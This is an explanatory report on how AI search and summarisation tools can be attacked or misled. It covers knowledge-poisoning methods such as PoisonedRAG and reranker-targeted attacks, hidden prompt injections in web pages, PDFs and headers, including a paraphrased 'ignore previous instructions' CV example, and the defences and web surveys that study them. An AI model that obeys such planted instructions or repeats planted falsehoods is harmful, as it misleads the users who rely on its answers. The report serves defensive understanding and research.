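# Security and reliability risks of AI search and summarisation tools

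## How AI search and summarisation tools work and where they can fail

An AI search tool fetches pages that look relevant to a query, and a language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next) uses them to write an answer in prose, usually with links. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, work this way, as do ChatGPT search and Perplexity. Summarisation tools do much the same with a narrower set of documents, such as a law firm's files or one long report. In this method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as what it learned in training.

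These tools fetch web pages because a model's training stops at some date and because readers can't check an answer that comes with no sources. But fetching also lets text from other people's pages into the answer, and anyone can publish a page. Even when the pages are trustworthy, the model can misreport their contents. Lawyers, consultants and researchers who copy such answers into their work also copy the errors, and some have had to explain those errors to a judge.

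Many people now read these answers. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, the company's conversational search, had more than 1 billion (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). By July, Google had combined the two into one search experience, according to Pichai (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, while 42% said they use chatbots to search for information.

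News is a smaller use of chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from a search engine. The gap partly reflects how few people in those markets use chatbots for news at all (9%). If respondents answered honestly, nearly half of those users always or often click through.

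### One query through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool, "Can I take a bicycle on the Norholm ferry?" (Norholm is an invented island.) Long before then, the tool or the search engine behind it will have collected pages, cut them into passages and stored them in an index.

The tool begins by rewriting the query, often into several. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. In its example, when a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model may also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the ferry, the tool might try "Norholm ferry bicycle charge" and "Norholm ferry luggage rules".

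Next it scores passages against each query. There are two common ways to do this. The older one matches words, and its standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in passage $d$, $|d|$ is the passage's length, and $L$ is the average passage length. The weight $\text{idf}(t)$ is larger for words that occur in fewer passages, so "Norholm" normally counts for more than "take". The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises a passage's score, and $b$ sets how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages.

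The other way compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the passage's:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

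Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. This simplified example uses three, which stand for boats, cycling, and shops or food. The ferry question has the vector (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Each of the three passages below also has a vector of length 5, so the cosine between the question and a passage is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25.

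| Passage | Vector | Cosine | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cycles travel free with every foot passenger to Norholm." | (3, 4, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.5 |
| "On board the Norholm ferry, take a seat in our café." | (4, 0, 3) | 16/25 = 0.64 | 2.3 |
| "Bicycle repairs and hire, two streets from the harbour." | (0, 4, 3) | 12/25 = 0.48 | 1.0 |

The BM25 column treats these three passages as the whole collection, ignores words like "the", and uses the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, with $\text{idf}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$ for a word found in $n$ of $N$ passages. Word matching puts the café first and the only useful passage last, because that passage contains "cycles" and the user typed "bicycle". Embeddings rank the passages correctly here but do worse with case numbers, product codes and rare surnames, which need exact matches, so many tools run both methods and merge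 the lists.

The tool then keeps the top $k$ passages, perhaps five or twenty. A passage that isn't kept has no influence on the answer, however good it is. Some tools add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each kept passage and puts the passages in a better order. A web search engine also weighs signals that the toy example leaves out. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised Gemini model that works alongside the company's ordinary ranking, quality and anti-spam systems.

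The tool combines the remaining retrieved passages with the developer's instructions and the user's question to form the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The model uses the context to write its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding citations to an answer. The model can cite sources as it writes, or it can draft the answer first and let a second pass find sources for it. Citing afterwards generally covered more of the sources that the answer should have cited. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims for checking, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for correct citations but covered only 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% and 74%. Nearly all the tests used one small model with 8 billion parameters,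 so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but the trade-off is still relevant. When a second pass adds the citations, the tool looks for a page to match a sentence it has already written, so the sentence may have come from somewhere other than the linked page.

The links also may not match the search results underneath. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Of the sites the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out probably explains part of this, since a page that ranks well for a query the model wrote can rank badly for the user's own query.

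### Instructions and evidence arrive in one stream

The model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions come first and the ferry passages later, perhaps with labels in between, but nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the labels as binding. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a website's form fields and have the database run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent because, as David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'".

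His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. In the ferry case, the café's page could include a line telling AI assistants to recommend the café to anyone who asks about Norholm. Indirect prompt injection is the name for this use of text in a retrieved page, file or message to give the model instructions. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give such text less weight or by marking retrieved passages as data. David C doubts that any such measure will remove the risk completely, and he advises designers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

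### The model tends to believe what it retrieved

An attacker can also write a false statement instead of instructions. Retrieval finds passages about the question, which the model then uses as evidence, but neither of the two formulas above contains a term for truth. If the winning passage were changed to "Cycles travel at double fare with every foot passenger to Norholm", its BM25 score would barely change, and its embedding would probably stay close to the original because the subject is the same.

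This habit would be hard to train away because it is what makes RAG useful. If the ferry company changed its fares last week, a model that rejected every source that contradicted its training would get the new fare wrong. But a page with a real new fare and a page with an invented one can look alike to the model. Search engines can use some evidence of quality, such as a site's record, which helps most where there are plenty of good pages. Google acknowledges that some uncommon or nonsensical searches hit a "data void", where the web holds little of quality, and it has tried to stop AI Overviews from appearing on them. It also accepts that where most web content on a topic takes one view, AI Mode's answer may do so too.

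### Where an outsider can interfere, and where errors need no help

| Stage | What an outsider can do | What goes wrong with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and indexing pages | Publish or edit a page that the tool will collect | The available pages are old, thin or satirical |
| Rewriting the query | Slip extra text into the query | The rewrite drops a condition, or follows the slant of the question |
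| Scoring and ranking | Word a page so that it scores well, or tamper with the scoring model | The right passage uses other words and misses the cut |
| Filling the context | Put instructions in text that the tool will retrieve | A passage arrives without the exception in the next paragraph |
| Writing the answer | Steer it through any of the earlier stages | The model misreads a page, blends two pages or adds something from training |
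| Attaching citations | Offer a page close enough to the claim to earn the link | The link leads to a page that does not bear the claim out |

Google acknowledges several entries in the right-hand column. It states in its document that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context, and may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where the attacker first acts: on the stored documents, on the retrieval step, on the context, or on private documents that the tool can be led to reveal through questions. Of the 64 attack papers it classifies, 42 describe attacks that begin with the stored documents, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly at that point. These are counts of academic papers and don't measure how often real attacks happen.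 The imbalance is still a concern, because filters that look for suspicious instructions can easily miss a fluent false page that contains none.

### Accurate, supported and real

An AI answer can be "right" in three separate ways: its claims can be true, the cited sources can support them, and those sources can be real and reliable. Here, an answer is *accurate* if it is true, whatever its citations show, and a claim is *supported* if the cited source says it, whether or not it is true. Some studies use "grounded" instead of "supported".

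Suppose the tool answers the ferry question in three sentences, each with a citation. In fact, bicycles do travel free, the last boat leaves at 19:30, and the crossing takes twenty minutes.

| Claim and citation | Accurate? | Supported? | Source real and reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bicycles travel free", citing the ferry company's timetable, which does not mention bicycles | Yes | No | Yes |
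| "The last boat leaves at 21:00", citing a traveller's blog from 2019, which gives that time | No | Yes | Real, but out of date |
| "The crossing takes twenty minutes", citing a harbour board report that nobody ever wrote | Yes | No | No |

Checking that the links open would reveal only the third problem. Comparing each page with the claim as well would reveal the first, but not the problem involving the last boat.

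Studies in this area don't use terms consistently. For Saxena and colleagues' "Answer Correctness" measure, human checkers gave a point only if the cited evidence backed every claim in the answer. This measures support, so a false answer copied faithfully from a false page would pass. They scored invented or out-of-collection sources separately. Google also relies on support when it defends AI Overviews, arguing that they generally don't "hallucinate" as other language models might because they show only information that high-quality results support. Even if that were always true, the answers would be only as accurate as the pages they draw on.

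In a study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues split the answers into 98,020 atomic claims (single statements that can be checked one at a time) and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The cited sites were, on average, more credible than the other results on the first page. However, a site's credibility was largely independent of whether its page supported the claim, so a link to a reputable site was very weak evidence that the sentence beside it matched the page.

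## False pages written to be retrieved

Someone without access to an AI search tool can still try to make it give a false answer by publishing a page and waiting for the tool to collect it. Text placed for this purpose is planted content, and research papers usually call the technique knowledge poisoning or corpus poisoning. It differs from indirect prompt injection because the text contains a false statement rather than instructions to the model.

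### Ranking well and persuading the model

A planted page must rank among the top $k$ passages for the query and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. In the ferry example, a rival boat operator might want people to believe that the Norholm ferry charges double for bicycles. If the tool ranks by embeddings and keeps three passages, the operator's page only has to score higher than the bicycle shop's, which came last with a cosine of 0.48. A page that only repeated the user's question would easily do that, but it would contain no fare for the model to report. A long article on island transport that mentioned the double fare once might lead the model to report that fare, but it could easily score too low to reach the top three.

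Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks $M$ questions $q_1,\dots,q_M$ and a false answer $r_i$ for each, then looks for the set of planted texts $\Gamma$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{LLM}\big(q_i,\;\mathcal{E}_k(q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=r_i\right]$$

Here $D$ is the honest collection, and $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of $k$ passages the tool retrieves for $q_i$ from the honest and planted texts combined. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the tool gives the output the attacker wanted.

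An attacker who can see neither the collection nor the model can't solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues built each planted text by joining two pieces end to end, written $p = s \oplus g$. The generation piece, $g$, is a short passage that would lead a model to the false answer if the model read nothing else. The retrieval piece, $s$, brings the whole text close to the question in the retriever's scoring. Splitting the text matters because the two aims can conflict, as they did for the boat operator.

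### What PoisonedRAG achieved

The tests used three collections that recur throughout this research. Natural Questions has questions people typed into Google and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages to search. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages found through Microsoft's Bing. Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each collection, planted five texts for each question, and had the tool retrieve five passages each time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

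Their comparison attacks show why both pieces matter. On Natural Questions, when they planted only the question, the tool retrieved the planted texts every time, but the model gave the false answer just 3% of the time. When they planted only the persuasive passage, the tool retrieved about half of the planted texts, and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the persuasive passage alone worked every time. Questions in that dataset are long and specific, so a passage that answers one probably resembles it already.

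These rates need careful interpretation. Five planted texts can fill all five retrieval places, and on Natural Questions they filled about 96% of those places, so the model rarely had a genuine passage to compare with the false ones. The scoring also counted any answer containing the attacker's words as a success. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. That is still very high for a few short texts among millions, especially as the attacker in this version knew nothing about the retriever.

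### Attacks with one page, and attacks on rerankers

Planting five pages for every question takes work and leaves a pattern that a defender might notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept that limit but used a different kind of text, which states that the usual answer was once correct, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several supposed authorities. This exploits the preference for newer information that makes RAG useful.

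Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG on four small models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With one text per question, its success rate was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG's was 22% to 46% across the same tests, also with one text per question. ToxicRAG's pages ranked first in the results less often than PoisonedRAG's, so its higher success rate probably came from more persuasive text.

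The collections in this study were small, however. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The HotpotQA index had 200 genuine passages. The MS-MARCO index had 9,139, and the attack's success rate was lowest there. A separate test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages suggested that the attack still works in larger collections, but it was run only once, with one model.

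None of these experiments included a reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues added one in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026). The retriever fetched 100 candidates, the reranker chose five, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote the answer. They had trained the reranker only on ordinary questions and passages, not on attacks, but PoisonedRAG's success rate on 500 Natural Questions still fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Because a reranker reads the question and the passage together, it can penalise an incoherent passage. The researchers also attached the question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained it.

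They then designed an attack for this setting. A language model writes the planted text according to rules about what rerankers favour, and an optimiser changes roughly 1% of the characters to raise the text's score. This restored the success rate to 72.2%. The optimiser needs the reranker's parameters, but many rerankers are public, and the attack still had a 63.0% success rate without the optimiser.

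| Attack and test | Planted texts per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, PaLM 2, no reranker (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| ToxicRAG, four small models, no reranker (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| PoisonedRAG, Llama 3 8B, with reranker (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 34.8% | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| New attack, Llama 3 8B, with reranker (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 53.0% |
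| New attack, with reranker (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 58.6% | not given | 31.6% |

The studies in the table use different questions, models and scoring, so small differences between their results mean little. Yang and colleagues kept the set-up fixed across their own experiments. On Natural Questions, a reranker cut the older attack's success by about half, but the new attack succeeded nearly as often with the reranker as the older one did without it.

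### Two cases on the live web

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried a much cruder method on real products, which he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It ranked him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other names were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, giving answers that were supported by a source but not accurate.

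Google replied that such searches are unrealistic, which is a fair point about the hot dog example. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's own data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. But people do search for the names of tradespeople, small companies and new acquaintances, and many of these have just as few pages about them.

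In an Oregon criminal case involving one such search, the FBI alleges that a man posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player, or sometimes as a rich Swiss property developer, and that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. According to a court document quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, but search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player because of his false social media posts. He also allegedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview containing this claim. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2026) notes that a criminal complaint is only an accusation and that a defendant is presumed innocent.

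The word "poisoned" comes from the headline. The quoted passage doesn't allege that he wrote the posts to fool an AI tool, and their obvious audience was the women. The alleged fraud didn't depend on AI either. Fortune (2026) describes photographs of him in team clothing and a video in which he appeared to sign an NFL contract. AI tools became involved when the women tried to check his story, and what looked like independent confirmation came from his own posts. If the allegation is right, ordinary lies online can mislead AI tools as planted content does, even when nobody wrote them for that purpose.

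### Why obscure topics are the easiest to capture

Both cases involved subjects with few honest pages, which makes each of the attacker's tasks easier. A new page enters the top $k$ when it scores higher than the $k$-th best honest passage. That passage may closely match the query if the subject is popular, but on an obscure subject it may be about something else, like the Norholm bicycle shop, and almost any page on the right subject will score higher.

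When there are few honest pages, the model's context may also contain nothing that contradicts the false claim. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. An undefended tool retrieved two planted passages that gave the number as five. One honest passage mentioned a catchphrase from the show, and the others were about pepper spray, because "OC" is also short for its active ingredient. Only the planted passages answered the question, so the model answered five instead of the correct number, four.

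A model may have learned the right answer about a television series in training, but it will seldom have learned anything about a local builder or a man on a dating app. Google's efforts to keep AI Overviews away from data voids address this problem directly, but the tool has to detect the void first. A single confidently worded page on the exact subject of the query can make it look as though the query has an answer.

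### From laboratory collections to the web

A planted page causes a false answer only if the tool collects it, ranks it highly and accepts it as true. Most of these experiments don't test the first step, because the researchers add the false text to the collection themselves. They also rank passages mainly by how well the text matches the question, without a web search engine's quality signals and spam filters. The published success rates therefore reflect what a model does with a planted page much more than how often such a page reaches it. On a well-covered subject, I expect a new page on an unknown site to fail far more often than in these experiments. Germain's experiment shows that ranking and spam filters can offer little protection when no other pages cover the subject.

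Other differences matter less than they first seem to. An attacker on the web can't know the exact query, and the tool may rewrite it, but when Yang and colleagues reworded the queries before retrieval, their attack's success rate only fell from 72.2% to 63.8%. A somewhat larger model doesn't solve the problem either. In Wei and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence gave PoisonedRAG's false answer to 95% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, about as often as the small models did. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the current rate could be lower.

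The laboratory results apply more directly to private collections, such as a firm's wiki or shared drive, which may have no spam filter and no record of which authors are reliable. Zou and colleagues point out that an insider could add the false text. Attackers could also add it to public reference sites. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

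### Filtering the retrieved passages

A tool can check retrieved text before passing it to the model. An early idea was to detect unnatural text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. This works badly because language models write planted text fluently. Yang and colleagues found that their planted texts had a higher average perplexity than genuine passages on Natural Questions, 55 against 32, but the ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would either miss many planted texts or discard many genuine passages.

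Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks:

- A second embedding model groups the retrieved passages by similarity, and the filter keeps the largest group.
- A word-matching check discards passages whose opening repeats the query too closely.
- A language model compares each passage with what it already believes, and drops strong contradictions unless there are signs of a genuine update.

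The first two checks are the default. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo and 100 questions per collection, they cut PoisonedRAG's success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. They added about 12 milliseconds per query. With the checks in place, accuracy under attack was close to its no-attack level on Natural Questions (74%, compared with 76%) and MS-MARCO (76%, compared with 82%), but remained 16 points lower on HotpotQA (58%, compared with 74%).

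Most of this gain came from word matching, which on its own cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4%. Grouping alone left it at 33%. An attacker who knows about the filter can reword the part of the text that echoes the query with almost no loss in ranking. This raised the success rate to 32% against the default filter. Turning on the language model check lowered it to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each query. Few people would wait that long for a search result, though a lawyer checking a filing might.

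The filter also needs enough passages to compare. When the tool retrieved only five, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the default checks, and the defence was reliable only with ten or more. The language model check depends on the model having information about the subject. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time, leaving the other two checks to remove the planted passages. They removed all 30, but an attacker who reworded the passages would have evaded them more easily.

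### Comparing sources with one another

Several defences check sources against each other. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one false passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others. TrustRAG removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and compares the rest with what the model learned in training. Both have trouble when planted passages outnumber genuine ones.

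ShieldRAG, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, drops passages with unusually low or high word overlap with the query, then generates a candidate answer from each remaining passage. It searches again using each candidate as a query, excluding the passages that produced the candidates. In the ferry case, the tool would search for evidence that bicycles pay double and for evidence that they travel free, without using the operator's page to support its own claim. The model then writes its answer from the new evidence and its own knowledge.

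Wei and colleagues attacked this system with five planted texts per question, drawn at random from three attack methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks' success rate fell from 64% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 88% to 14% on HotpotQA. ShieldRAG called the language model nine times per query on average and took 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as an undefended tool. TrustRAG was faster but less effective in the same tests. It took about twice as long as an undefended tool and cut the attacks' success rate on Natural Questions to 13%.

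Part of ShieldRAG's protection comes from the model's own knowledge. When the step that uses this knowledge was removed, the attack success rate on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%. That knowledge corrected the answer about *The O.C.*, but it would be little help with the alleged football player. Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the word-overlap thresholds and could rewrite the planted texts up to ten times per question. The success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. They didn't test an attacker who plants extra pages for the second search to find, which seems the obvious next attack to try.

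| Defence | Attack and collection | Success without it | Success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, default checks (Bin Munir and colleagues) | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | About 12 ms per query |
| ShieldRAG (Wei and colleagues) | Three attacks mixed, Natural Questions | 64% | 5% | 4.9 times the running time |
| TrustRAG (Yang and colleagues) | New reranker attack, Natural Questions | 72.2% | 48.0% | 5.0 times the running time |
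| RobustRAG (Yang and colleagues) | New reranker attack, Natural Questions | 72.2% | 69.2% | 7.5 times the running time |

The lower two rows give reason for caution about the upper two. TrustRAG looked strong against older attacks but stopped only about a third of the successes of a later one. No published test has tried TRIS or ShieldRAG against that later attack. Bin Munir and colleagues also report that RobustRAG was competitive with TRIS under fairer settings, and that they found no clear difference between TRIS and TrustRAG in a small test against attackers who used rewording.

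Agreement among sources can also lead a defence to mistake honest pages for planted ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which identifies the words in each passage that push the model hardest towards an answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across passages. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of honest retrievals. On 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. Five honest pages that give the same ferry time look a lot like five planted ones. At the balanced setting, a phrase had to recur in at least four of the five retrieved passages, so one planted page of the ToxicRAG kind shouldn't trigger the alarm by itself.

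Xu and colleagues identify a wider gap in their survey of RAG security. Of the 64 attack papers it covers, 31 study attacks on queries or records that the attacker can't list in advance, such as any future question about a given company. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such targets. The defences above mostly inspect one query at a time, so a campaign that slightly biases hundreds of answers could pass each inspection.

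### Recording provenance and tracing a wrong answer

Provenance is a record of where each passage came from: the site or file, the author if known, and the dates when it was changed and when the tool collected it. It can show that five agreeing pages all appeared on the same day, or that a claim about a footballer goes back to his own account, though not that a passage is true. That would have helped the women in the Oregon case, who needed to know whether the AI Overview had any source besides the man himself. Xu and colleagues found that few defences work on the stored documents, as provenance does.

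Tracing starts after someone has noticed a wrong answer. RAGForensics takes the question and the false answer and uses a language model to search the retrieved texts for the ones that caused it. Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAGForensics to compare it with TRACE. It caught between 85% and 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks, depending on the model and collection, and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE caught at least 95% at a setting chosen for high detection, usually in much less time, and doesn't require the false answer as input. But TRACE has to compute gradients inside the model, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't run it on that model.

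Tracing is slow to protect users, because it begins only after at least one of them has received the false answer and somebody has doubted it. Its value is in repairing the index. Correcting one answer by hand leaves the planted page in the index, where the tool can retrieve it again for the next person who asks. Once the operator knows which document caused the error, they can delete it and use the provenance record to look for others from the same source.

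## Hidden instructions in pages, links and stored memory

Indirect prompt injection can be harder to trace than a planted page, where an investigator can read the false statement, because the text that changed the answer may be invisible and the page's visible content accurate. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an early account of the technique in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), which studies attacks on applications with a language model built in. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched the web to see who was using the technique and why.

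### From invisible text to a changed summary

Suppose the café on the Norholm ferry puts its request for a recommendation on its menu page, in white text on a white background. A browser applies the page's styling, so a visitor sees the menu and some blank space below it.

An AI search tool often extracts a page's words and discards the styling, so the café's white sentence becomes ordinary text alongside the menu prices. When someone asks how to spend the crossing, the tool retrieves this text, and the model may treat the sentence as a request to carry out. If it does, its answer recommends the café and links to the menu. Even a careful reader who follows the link finds a real menu and nothing to explain the recommendation.

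Authors can hide text in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code, metadata written for search engines, and HTTP headers, which are lines a server sends ahead of the page. They can also make displayed text hard to see by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it, placing it beyond the edge of the screen or covering it with something else. White-on-white text is much older than language models. Website owners once used it to influence search engines, as Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

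The same trick works in PDFs, because software that extracts a PDF's text normally collects every character stored in the file, whatever its size or colour. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads an image of the page, normally misses white text on a white background. A tool's vulnerability to this trick therefore depends partly on how it turns a document into text, which its users rarely know.

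### How common these instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion URLs from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and searched for them, finding 27,860 matches.

Many of the matches were harmless, because security tutorials and news stories quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected examples and kept text only if it worked as an instruction to a machine. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without inspection, reasoning that such phrases are very unlikely to appear there for any other purpose. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

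Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are, because the researchers searched the other two sources specifically for suspicious phrases. About one Common Crawl URL in 124,000 contained a confirmed injection, and those URLs came from just 285 hosts.

The total is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. A site owner can put the same instruction on every page by adding one line to the server's settings. The researchers grouped the instructions by wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts.

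About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The researchers opened the remaining pages in a browser in January 2026 and found 2,703 instances hidden by styling or layout and 236 that a visitor could see. Most of the others had disappeared since the crawl. However, among the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

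HTTP headers held 7,887 instances, just over half of the total. A header is a poor place for an instruction meant to change a summary, because a tool that gives its model only the page's text leaves out the header. These instructions make more sense as messages to crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk.

These counts are lower bounds. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed instructions in unusual wording, most other languages or images. It would also have missed instructions that sites show only to particular AI visitors.

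### Pranks, promotion and keeping AI out

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. Some instructions received more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
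| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the motive isn't always clear from an instruction's wording. An owner whose page tells crawlers to output random numbers may be playing a prank or trying to make the site useless to companies that copy it. Site operators had added 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. 18% were in material that someone else had placed on the site, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts.

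Site owners have a reason to try this. They usually turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit, but compliance is voluntary and some AI crawlers ignore it. An instruction in the page is very easy to add. Some owners use one to detect automated sign-ups, by hiding a request on the form that asks any AI system to include a certain word. A person filling in the form won't see the request, so an entry containing the word probably came from a machine.

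Instructions to AI systems can also be open and well meant. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a visible request that AI agents not follow the commands quoted in the article.

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl. A pattern search picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each phrase as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as one telling assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to add useful context to summaries, promote a business or deter AI systems. One deterrent sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

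Google also found a smaller group of malicious instructions to steal data or delete the user's files. Most seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It says this is because these attacks used to be difficult, and even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Promotion is easier because it can benefit a business even if an assistant mentions it only occasionally.

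Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The trend supports Google's view that interest is growing but doesn't show how large the problem has become.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained hidden text for AI systems that screen advertisements, stating that the advertisement had already passed review and should be approved. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an advertisement checker in use.

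### How often models followed them

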